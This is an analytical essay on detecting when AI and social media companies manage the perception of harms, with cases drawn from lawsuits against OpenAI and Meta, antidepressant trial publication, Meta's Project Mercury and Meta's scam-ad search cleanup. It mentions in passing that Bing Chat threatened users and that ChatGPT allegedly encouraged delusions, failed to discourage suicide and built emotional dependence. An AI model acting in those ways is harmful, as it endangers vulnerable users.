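# Detecting when AI developers manage the perception of harms instead of addressing them

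## What it means to manage the perception of a harm

A company that learns its product is hurting people can reduce the harm or make it less visible to regulators, journalists and customers. Perception management means changing what outsiders believe about a harm without a matching change in the harm itself. Cigarette makers, oil companies, drug manufacturers, carmakers and social media firms have all been accused of it. Families and US states have made similar accusations against developers of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

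A real repair and an apparent one can look the same to outsiders. Suppose a company's chatbot answers health questions. In March, staff read a random sample of conversations about prescribed medicines and find that the chatbot encourages the user to stop taking them in 40 of every 1,000. In May, the company announces that it has strengthened its safeguards for health conversations. If its engineers retrained the model, the underlying system that produces the answers, and a new random sample shows a rate of 6 in 1,000, the repair is real. But suppose they only wrote a filter that recognises the few dozen questions journalists had published with the chatbot's bad answers, and returns a careful reply to those. The same announcement would still be literally true, and a journalist who retyped the published questions would see the same improvement. Ordinary users, who phrase their questions differently,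 would still get the bad advice in about 40 of every 1,000 conversations.

The definition does not depend on motive. The engineers may have honestly expected the filter to catch most bad answers, in which case the company misled the public by accident. Accusers nearly always mean that the company knew it was misleading the public, and to establish that, they need dates showing when it knew.

### The knowledge, statement and action test

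The test compares what a company knew, said and did on the same date. In May the invented company knows the March figure, has installed a filter and says it has strengthened its safeguards. Nothing yet proves bad faith. In June its staff draw another sample and again find 40 in 1,000. If the company then leaves the announcement standing and does nothing more, what it says and does no longer fits what it knows, and the case against it is strong from June.

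A reassurance should be judged by what the company knew when it gave it, because a problem found in 2026 does not make a reassurance from 2024 a lie. The claim that "the company knew" also needs care, since a memo that no manager opened is poor evidence of what the chief executive believed.

A developer's silence about a harm is hard to classify. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. If the patches worked, they reduced the harm, and "managing perception" is the wrong label. But without a report, outsiders couldn't learn from the failure and lost one way to check the fix.

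A mismatch can also be innocent if the company did not know about the harm. This excuse is weaker for technology firms than for most. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of their products routinely collect data about users, so the firms may come across harm in their ordinary work. But a company doesn't know what its stored conversations show until somebody reads or counts them. Disproving the excuse therefore requires a dated record that a finding reached someone with the power to act.

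The study that allegedly showed the company the harm may have been weak, with too few users, unusual users or no comparison group. It helps to check whether the company relied on equally weak studies when it liked the results. Experts may also have disagreed, and a company that cites a real dispute isn't concealing anything unless its own staff had privately reached a conclusion. Finally, fixing a harm can take time. A slow fix leaves evidence, such as assigned staff, a budget, failed attempts and later measurements, and an honest company describes it as unfinished.

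### Grades of evidence

People who write about corporate concealment often run together materials of very different strength.

| Grade | What it can show about concealment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint, the filing that opens a lawsuit | What the accuser undertakes to prove | Whether any of it is true |
| Press report of a document | That a journalist obtained a record with certain contents | The surrounding pages, and whether anyone carried out the plan |
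| The document itself | What its author wrote, and when | Who read it, and whether the author was right |
| Sworn testimony | What a named person asserts under penalty of perjury | Errors of memory, and the witness's own interests |
| Court finding | That a judge or jury accepted a fact on the evidence before them | Facts outside the question the court had to decide, and any appeal |
| Settlement without admission | That the company preferred the terms to the risks of going on | Whether the accusation was true |

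Reuters's reporting on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements is a secondhand account, whereas the cigarette companies' own files can be read directly in public archives.

The newest large cases against a chatbot developer are still allegations. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful. This charge fits the test of knowledge, statement and action. The states cite warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs, which they allege should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. They cite OpenAI's assurances to parents as the statement, and hurried releases with too little safety testing as the action. The eight suits share the same lawyers and large identical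 passages, so they do little to corroborate each other.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with tighter limits and parental controls. If these measures work, they are good evidence that OpenAI is addressing the harms. Neither the measures nor the complaints establish what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made its earlier claims.

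A settlement can leave open whether a company concealed harm, as Meta's did. In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms for teenagers, while denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing. The Associated Press put the sum at up to $18 billion. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the trial ended without a verdict or testimony from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. James Steyer, who heads the advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the deal partly to "devastating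 evidence" emerging at the trial. He may be right, but a company facing nearly every state at once has reason to settle even claims it expects to defeat.

Lawsuits produce evidence as well as accusations because of discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence, but a company loses that privilege under the crime-fraud exception if it sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. A court can also issue a protective order limiting who may see the documents, so a plaintiff's lawyers may read a memo years before the public does. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, a court or the public.

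Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or items in which a harm occurs, such as the 40 in 1,000 above. Selective publication means publishing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones, which can mislead even when every published result is correct. A held-out test uses cases the company could not have known anyone would check, and it would have quickly exposed the invented company's filter. In data donation, users voluntarily give researchers their own exported records, such as chat histories.

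### What differs for AI products

Chatbot conversations are private, so usually only the user sees a bad answer, whereas thousands of people see a misleading advertisement. The user may be a child, may be unwell, and may not recognise the answer as bad. Nobody outside the company can estimate how common bad answers are from what they happen to see.

A developer can also replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter without notice and under the same product name. An outside test from April may therefore not apply to the system in use in May. This hurts honest developers too, because they cannot easily prove a real repair to outsiders who have no access to the old version.

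Injuries are often psychological, or physical with a psychological cause. Bernard and Hendrix list several harms from the states' complaints, including encouraging paranoia and delusions, failing to discourage suicide, and mimicking emotion in ways that build dependence. Causation is hard to establish in such cases because the user may have been ill before the first message, and distress may lead to a long conversation as well as result from it.

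The developer holds nearly all the records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies generate and control the data scientists would need to judge them, and that the companies' researchers generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. Their examples come mostly from social media, but the description fits chatbots at least as well. However, a chatbot developer may hold the full text of every exchange, while no cigarette company had a record of every cigarette a customer smoked. When a court compels disclosure, the evidence could therefore be far more exact than in the tobacco cases, provided the company kept it.

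### The comparison with tobacco

When commentators say AI is having its "Big Tobacco moment", they often mean the lawsuits. In the 1990s almost every US state sued the cigarette companies, and the settlements cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. Stan (2026) argues in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that AI companies are starting to face the same kind of legal action. Florida filed an 83-page complaint against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and by then more than 20 suits were pending against the company. This is a reasonable forecast about litigation, but it implies little about concealment, because a plaintiff can win a case over a dangerous design without showing that anyone hid the danger.

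Casper and colleagues make a bolder comparison, about conduct. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which they promoted science that cast doubt on the risk, then told the press that the evidence was too weak to act on. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing an AI bill in California, and invite the reader to guess which is which. They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not list.

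AI developers' public statements do resemble those of the tobacco companies, but a person who sincerely thinks the evidence is thin and a person withholding a damning study will write much the same sentence. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. The tobacco case was so strong because the companies' private papers could be compared with their public denials. AI developers have made many public statements, but most of the evidence of private knowledge is still missing.

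*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies bend AI regulation to their own interests, drawn partly from earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Two people read each of 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification was that "regulation stifles innovation."

The numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers chose the articles. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum because the articles concerned this kind of influence, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around four global AI events. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, wrongly describes all 100 as coverage of those events. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of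 the Reuters ones. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before they conferred, the two readers agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on.

The study is of narrower use for detecting concealment than its headline figures suggest. Most of the 27 mechanisms, such as political donations or officials who take industry jobs, affect rules rather than beliefs about a harm. Two come close to perception management: "undermining risks/harms", which covers disregarding, minimising or hiding them, and "ethics washing", which is posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. The first category includes both companies that ignore a risk and companies that hide it, which the knowledge, statement and action test is meant to tell apart. The study also relies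 on news articles, which can contain only what journalists had already found out. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and make no claim about causes. Their list is a good guide to where to look, but it cannot show that a particular developer concealed a particular harm.

One argument is that AI companies manage perception in the opposite way to tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer unwelcome findings by calling for more research. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives publicise the danger that their systems might one day wipe out civilisation, and so draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites the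 executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and did not observe it, and the President of the European Commission, who began to speak of extinction that September and some months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events fit his account, but they would fit just as well if the executives believed their own warnings and would not stop while rivals continued. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document that would show which explanation is right, and he grants that a secret agreement is unlikely.

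A company could both warn about future harms and deny present ones, but the two call for different evidence. In November 2026, nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups allege the companies knowingly build technology that poses catastrophic risks. Where executives have publicly warned of such risks, their statements match what they knew, and the dispute is over their actions. The eight states accuse OpenAI of reassuring the public about harms it should have known about, and that charge depends on internal records.

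*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of Kayser-Bril's claim, that doomsday accounts of AI make people care less about its present problems. It found that they do not, as participants still ranked bias, misinformation and job losses above extinction. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a summary by Hoes reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. This is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowds out ordinary people's concern about present harms. But Kayser-Bril's complaint is largely about politicians, whose attention is scarcer and whom companies can lobby in person.

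## Research that is stopped, edited or left unpublished

A company that studies its own product also decides who sees the results. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on its users' mood, and its developer runs twenty studies, each with a 5% chance of finding an improvement by luck. On average, one study will find an improvement. If the developer publishes that one and leaves the other nineteen unpublished, readers will conclude that the chatbot lifts people's mood. Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, according to Sparks (2009) in *Prying Open the File Drawer*. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals were filled with the 5% of studies that had found an effect by chance.

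Editing does similar damage. Most studies measure several things, and whoever writes one up can lead with the measure that came out well.

To measure how distorted a published record is, researchers need a list of all the studies, made before anyone knew the results, and then have to check what happened to each one. Such lists are rare. The best-known comparison used one kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States.

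### Antidepressant trials

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application. It states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results using that method and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article matching each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, eventually by certified letter.

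| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the verdict | Article presents the trial as positive despite the verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The articles covered 51 trials and presented 48 of them (94%) as favourable. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials favourable.

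Turner and colleagues also measured how much more effective the drugs appeared in journals than in the full FDA record. They used Hedges's g, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA record and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. For individual drugs, the effect in the journals was 11% to 69% larger.

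The FDA's own figures for the published trials alone give 0.37, so unpublished trials account for roughly 0.06 of the gap and the way people wrote up the published ones accounts for roughly 0.04. In all 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's verdict, the result for the outcome the company had named in advance was not statistically significant. Nine articles left that result out, and two placed it below a more favorable one.

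Each drug beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials. Their figures measure the distortion very well, but they could not tell whether companies had held the missing papers back or journals had turned them down. Turner and colleagues also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some results they counted as unpublished had been published.

Published studies do not always reveal that others are missing. Statisticians often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's effect against its size and tends to look lopsided when small trials with disappointing results are absent. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the plots of the published trials are not visibly lopsided, although nearly a third of the trials were missing.

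Rules requiring researchers to register clinical trials took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Articles matched the FDA's verdict for 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way. The inflation of the drugs' apparent effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, were never published in a journal, and Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of them. This is consistent with registration discouraging omission, but the numbers are small, and at least two other trials with no registry number listed were published.

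### Project Mercury

Social media companies don't have to enter their studies in any such register, and a study that one of them abandons can stay unknown for years. The public learned of Project Mercury, a study Meta ran in 2020, through a lawsuit. On 21 November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which they urged the judge to let their case go to trial. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes what the lawyers took from documents Meta handed over in discovery.

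Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher allegedly disagreed in writing: "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would be like the tobacco industry knowing that cigarettes were bad and keeping that to itself.

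Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by LegalReader, he called Mercury a pilot, the first stage of a design meant to overcome expectation effects, which are changes that people report because they expect them. For example, someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after quitting, regardless of Facebook's actual effect. Stone said the pilot did not eliminate these effects, so the study did not continue. Fast Company reports that, according to Stone, this failure was what disappointed the company.

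This is a serious objection. People know when they have quit Facebook, so a deactivation study has no placebo, and the outcomes here were feelings that participants reported themselves. The remark about the "media narrative", which the plaintiffs treat as an excuse, also roughly describes an expectation effect. If the remark dates from 2020, Stone did not invent the explanation in response to the lawsuit. But Meta seems to have raised the objection after seeing the result, and at least one of its own researchers rejected it.

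The study plan would be the most useful evidence. Meta's account would be much more credible if, before the fieldwork, the team had written in the plan that the study was a pilot, how they would detect expectation effects, and what condition had to be met to continue. The data could also help if participants had said beforehand how they thought Facebook affected them. The results would support Stone if only the participants who expected to improve did so, and the researcher if those who expected no change improved just as much.

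Meta controls the product, so it could have changed the feed for some consenting users without telling them which version they had, which would have removed much of the problem. If Meta later ran or budgeted for such experiments, that would suggest it had abandoned only the method and still wanted to answer the question. It would also help to know whether Meta stopped studies that had the same weakness but flattering results.

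The plaintiffs also allege that Meta, despite this work, told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Fast Company quotes them as saying that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew." To judge this allegation, investigators would need the exact question, the exact answer and the date on which whoever drafted the answer received the result. A one-week pilot does not quantify harm to teenage girls unless they were its participants, so a narrow answer could have been accurate. It could still have misled Congress if Meta knew of a relevant result and left it out.

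When the brief appeared, the public could not read the documents it cited. Meta had asked the court to strike them, though Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes", a claim readers cannot check without the surrounding pages.

In the 2026 *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge declined to end one such case before trial, brought by the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. The ruling means a jury could reasonably find for the district, but it does not establish that Meta buried anything. The *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* in the states' separate case, which ended in the August settlement, was similar. In that order, the court declined to rule on the particular statements behind the deception claims because neither side had identified them.

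### OpenAI's economic research

Mercury is a known study with a reported result. The dispute over OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy is vaguer, and much of it relies on unnamed sources.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses, a story recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left OpenAI in September. According to Wired's sources, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", and at least one other member of the team had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Cunningham moved to METR, a nonprofit that develops tests of AI models for threats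 to public safety. It also reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control.

OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it is the leading company putting AI into the world as well as a research institution. Wired saw the message, in which Kwon did not propose avoiding hard subjects. His argument could be a promise to work on problems as well as describe them, or a reason to hold back a finding until the company has a remedy to offer with it.

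In April 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun made a more specific accusation in a New York Times essay about the fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass". Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the essay, lists five topics on which, according to Sun's unnamed sources, Lehane had killed or sidelined research:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap among ChatGPT's users
- the difference in use between cities and the countryside
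- the ways ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Sun's sources also described a rule that OpenAI would release nothing about a problem until it had a solution. Sun mentions more than 50 interviews for the essay in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but that figure covers the whole piece and does not show how many people confirmed this part. Saunders points out that the claim about the stopped studies was the only one in the essay that relied on anonymous sources.

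Lehane answered under his own name that OpenAI wants to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders observes that Lehane did not deny dropping some kinds of research. His answer is a reasonable argument against long-run forecasting, which Saunders himself considers premature for such a new technology, but a weak one against the other four topics. Counting how many women use ChatGPT, or measuring how much electricity its data centres use, is applied work.

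OpenAI has published on this subject, which complicates the accusation. In September 2025, its *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that the gender gap was shrinking, so the subject was not forbidden seven months before Sun's essay. Perhaps the policy changed, the sidelined study was a different one, or the sources overstated their case. However, a company that publishes selectively would also have had reason to publish a finding that the gap was closing.

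The research has not stopped. According to Enterprise DNA, the company launched a programme in June 2026 that gives independent economists access to its data. OpenAI published *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) in September and *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists, in November. One of the second study's headline findings is that 98% of the scientists surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

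This supports Friedlander's claim of expansion, but it does not address the sources' complaint about unpublished work, and the headline findings are mostly positive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) is more useful as a check, because anyone can download its figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and look for patterns that the company did not mention. The programme for outside economists could be an even better check if its contracts let them publish without OpenAI's consent.

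Saunders's account of the accusation doesn't include a damaging result. He concedes that nobody outside the company knows what the five studies would have found, so the word "suppression", which he uses repeatedly, is too strong. Dropping a question differs from hiding an answer because the company doesn't learn the answer either. The difference is smaller if managers dropped the question because they had guessed the answer or seen early figures. A list of the projects, with the dates when each produced its first results and when Lehane's staff stepped in, would show which of these happened.

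### Unfavourable results that developers publish

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, which in January 2026 released research on people who had let its chatbot, Claude, make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. One had told Claude, "You made me do stupid things". Anthropic also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude Code, its programming assistant, finished their tasks not much faster than those who didn't and understood the work less well when quizzed. OpenAI has released unwelcome findings too, including a 2025 study with MIT that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness.

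Such papers prove that a bad result can get out of the company, but they don't show how many do not, so they are weak evidence of general candour. Antidepressant makers honestly reported three of the 36 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, but not the other 33.

Publishing bad results can also benefit a company. As Saunders notes, Anthropic's brand rests partly on doing so, and an internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak. A finding that programmers learn less when an AI helps them reflects badly on the whole industry, so it does little harm to any one company. Better evidence of candour would be a damaging result about a company's own product, published before journalists or lawyers obtained it, and followed by a second measurement after the company tried to fix the problem.

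Whatever a developer's motive for publishing research on a harm, publication shows that it knew about the harm by that date. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that users regretted handing decisions to Claude, so it cannot later claim it did not know, and outsiders can ask what it has changed since.

### Signs visible from outside

The end of a regular series of reports can be a sign that a developer is managing perception, but a series may also stop because the team has moved to other work, the question has been answered, or a product change has made new figures incomparable with old ones. This sign also misses many cases. Mercury was not part of any public series, so outsiders had no missing report to notice when it ended, and OpenAI's output was growing during the period when sources said topics were disappearing.

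Departures are easier to see than unpublished research. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 and wrote publicly that so many people now reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him. His statement is first-hand and under his own name, so it is better evidence than most of what Wired's sources supplied. But he described heavy review and did not say that anyone had forbidden a conclusion.

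Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI broke up Brundage's team, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI, and moved the team's economists under the chief economist. It also reports that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August. Departures at that rate leave many topics without the people who wrote about them, whether or not anyone has suppressed a result, and AI researchers often change jobs for higher pay. A departure is stronger evidence of suppression when the person who left names a paper that managers held up and a colleague independently gives the same account.

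A company can drop a topic from a report series that it continues to publish. The simplest check is to compare two editions and look for a measure missing from the later one. OpenAI has published figures showing a shrinking gender gap, so leaving them out of a later edition would raise the question of whether the gap had stopped shrinking. The omission could also be innocent, caused by a new definition, a privacy rule about small groups or a paper delayed at a journal. Asking for the figure takes little effort, and if the company has it but refuses to share it and gives no reason, the refusal is more informative than the omission.

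Review by a public affairs department is perhaps the sign that outsiders most easily overrate. Chatterji worked under Lehane, so Lehane could have intervened, but this does not show that he did. OpenAI's website labels the 2025 usage study and the September 2026 report on workers "Global Affairs", but not the November study of scientists. The label may only reflect who wrote the announcement. Companies also have decent reasons to read research before it is published, including protecting users' privacy and trade secrets. The important question is whether reviewers may change a conclusion or only correct errors, and answering it requires the drafts.

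### What a registry of internal AI studies would record

A registry of planned studies would remove much of this guesswork. If it followed the FDA's model, a developer would file an entry before seeing any data, giving the date, the question, the model version, the kind of users and their ages, the main measure and the planned analysis. If the work has stages, the entry should also state the condition for moving to the next one, which by itself could have done much to settle the argument over Mercury.

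While a study runs, the registry would log each change to the plan, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever ordered it. After the study ends, the developer would report the result on the main measure by a fixed deadline, whether or not anyone had written a paper, and deposit the data with a body able to repeat the analysis. A developer that stopped a study would say who made the decision and which results they had seen by then. Turner and colleagues ask for something similar in medicine. They think a company that leaves a trial unpublished owes the public a convincing reason. To protect trade secrets, the registry could show each entry to a regulator at once and to the public some months later.

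AI studies would be harder to register than drug trials. A drug trial needs patients and doctors, so people outside the company know that it took place. An analyst at a chatbot company can count harmful answers in stored conversations in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing. Because the data already exist, the analyst can also look at the results first and register the study only if they are favorable. To prevent this, the registry would need the company's logs of who had searched the conversations and when.

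The registry would also have to define what counts as a study. If every query counts, the important entries will be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones, and if only formal studies count, staff will learn to call their work something else. A workable definition might be any analysis that estimates how common a listed harm is, or what causes it, and that goes to someone with the power to change the product. The registry would still miss questions that a company decides not to investigate, which is roughly what Sun's sources allege about OpenAI.

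Drug companies register their studies with the FDA because they cannot sell a drug otherwise. Most AI developers need no such permission to release a chatbot. Unless a law or a court settlement required them to register every study, they could register only those they expected to have favorable results, and the registry would then over-represent such results, as journals do.

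## Improvements that appear only where outsiders look

Regulators and journalists can rarely measure a harm across a whole product, so they check a sample, such as the results of a search or a laboratory test, and assume that the rest changes in the same way. A company that knows which sample they check can improve that sample alone, as Volkswagen did with software that cut a diesel car's emissions when it recognised an official test. A sign of this is that the harm falls sharply in the sample but hardly changes in places the company did not expect anyone to check.

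### Scam advertisements in Japan

The best-documented case in social media comes from internal Meta files that Reuters described in December 2025, in a story Interaksyon reprinted as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset by Facebook and Instagram advertisements for bogus investments and for products with AI-faked celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would reduce fraud but also cost it revenue.

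Staff noticed that the regulators were judging Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta had opened the library in 2018 as a transparency tool. One document called the regulators' searches a "simple test" of how well the company tackled scams.

Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan typed into the library to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. They wrote that they wanted bad ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and they called what they were managing "prevalence perception". By the end they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. A legislator from the governing party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did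 not impose the verification rule, though Reuters's account does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

Meta then put the tactic into a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff built a list of keywords that regulators might type.

Meta also changed the ad library. Searches now showed only active ads by default, so ads that Meta had already blocked dropped out of the results. Meta ran its fraud checks again on any ad that appeared in a new search. These repeat checks removed real scams, but only those that somebody had searched for, so a researcher who repeated a search might see an improvement that the first search had caused.

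### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because Meta removes them from its platforms too. He added that when fewer scam ads show up in the library, "that means there are fewer scam ads on the platform."

Stone is right that each deletion was real enforcement, and some people in Japan presumably kept their savings because of it. But he can draw conclusions about the whole platform from the library only if the searches are a fair sample of all the ads, and staff chose these searches because regulators used them. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the searches regulators use find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 brings the regulators' count to zero but reduces the total by only 5%.

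Those figures are invented. Reuters does not report the total number of scam ads in Japan before and after the effort, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of the improvement was confined to the searches. The main evidence against Meta is what its staff wrote about the effort's purpose.

Stone also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. This is better evidence, since users report what they see in ordinary use, but they may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions the value of a fall in reports, given that Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid ones. That estimate covered reports of fraudulent messages, so the doubt applies less directly to ads. Platformer also notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, which would show whether they have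 actually declined.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% before anyone reported them. The number of removals rises when a company gets better at catching scam ads, but also when scammers post more of them.

### Scam revenue outside the watched places

Meta had broader measures than its library searches. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the two reporters' prize-winning stories, describes a December 2024 estimate that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Such ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another document. An estimate that also included banned goods was 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

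Stone called the wider estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and declined to give a corrected one. In early 2026 another Meta manager, Rima Amin, gave one at a London conference, saying that real scams "might" have brought in 3–4% of the year's revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). Her correction is reasonable, and it roughly confirms the narrower internal figure of $7 billion, which is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

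Meta was trying to avoid having to verify all advertisers worldwide. In the files, staff estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024. They thought Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. According to the documents, the company chose a "reactive only" stance and would verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone disputes that this was ever Meta's policy.

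Taiwan did require advertiser verification, and Meta's tests showed that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that had made it compulsory. But scammers often aim one ad at several countries. When Meta's system could no longer show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often elsewhere, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. According to a document from March 2025, the money had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries," and "this would go for harm as well."

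Taiwan's improvement was real, unlike an improvement confined to search results. Its government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year in which it also ran its own AI scanner and a portal for citizens' reports. But part of the harm had moved abroad, which a regulator looking only at Taiwan could not have seen. Detecting that shift requires figures from several countries for the same months.

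Meta was also able to reduce the harm at its source. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Whatever the reason for the rebound, Meta could measure banned ads across a whole market and halve their share of revenue within months, so it did not have to rely on library searches.

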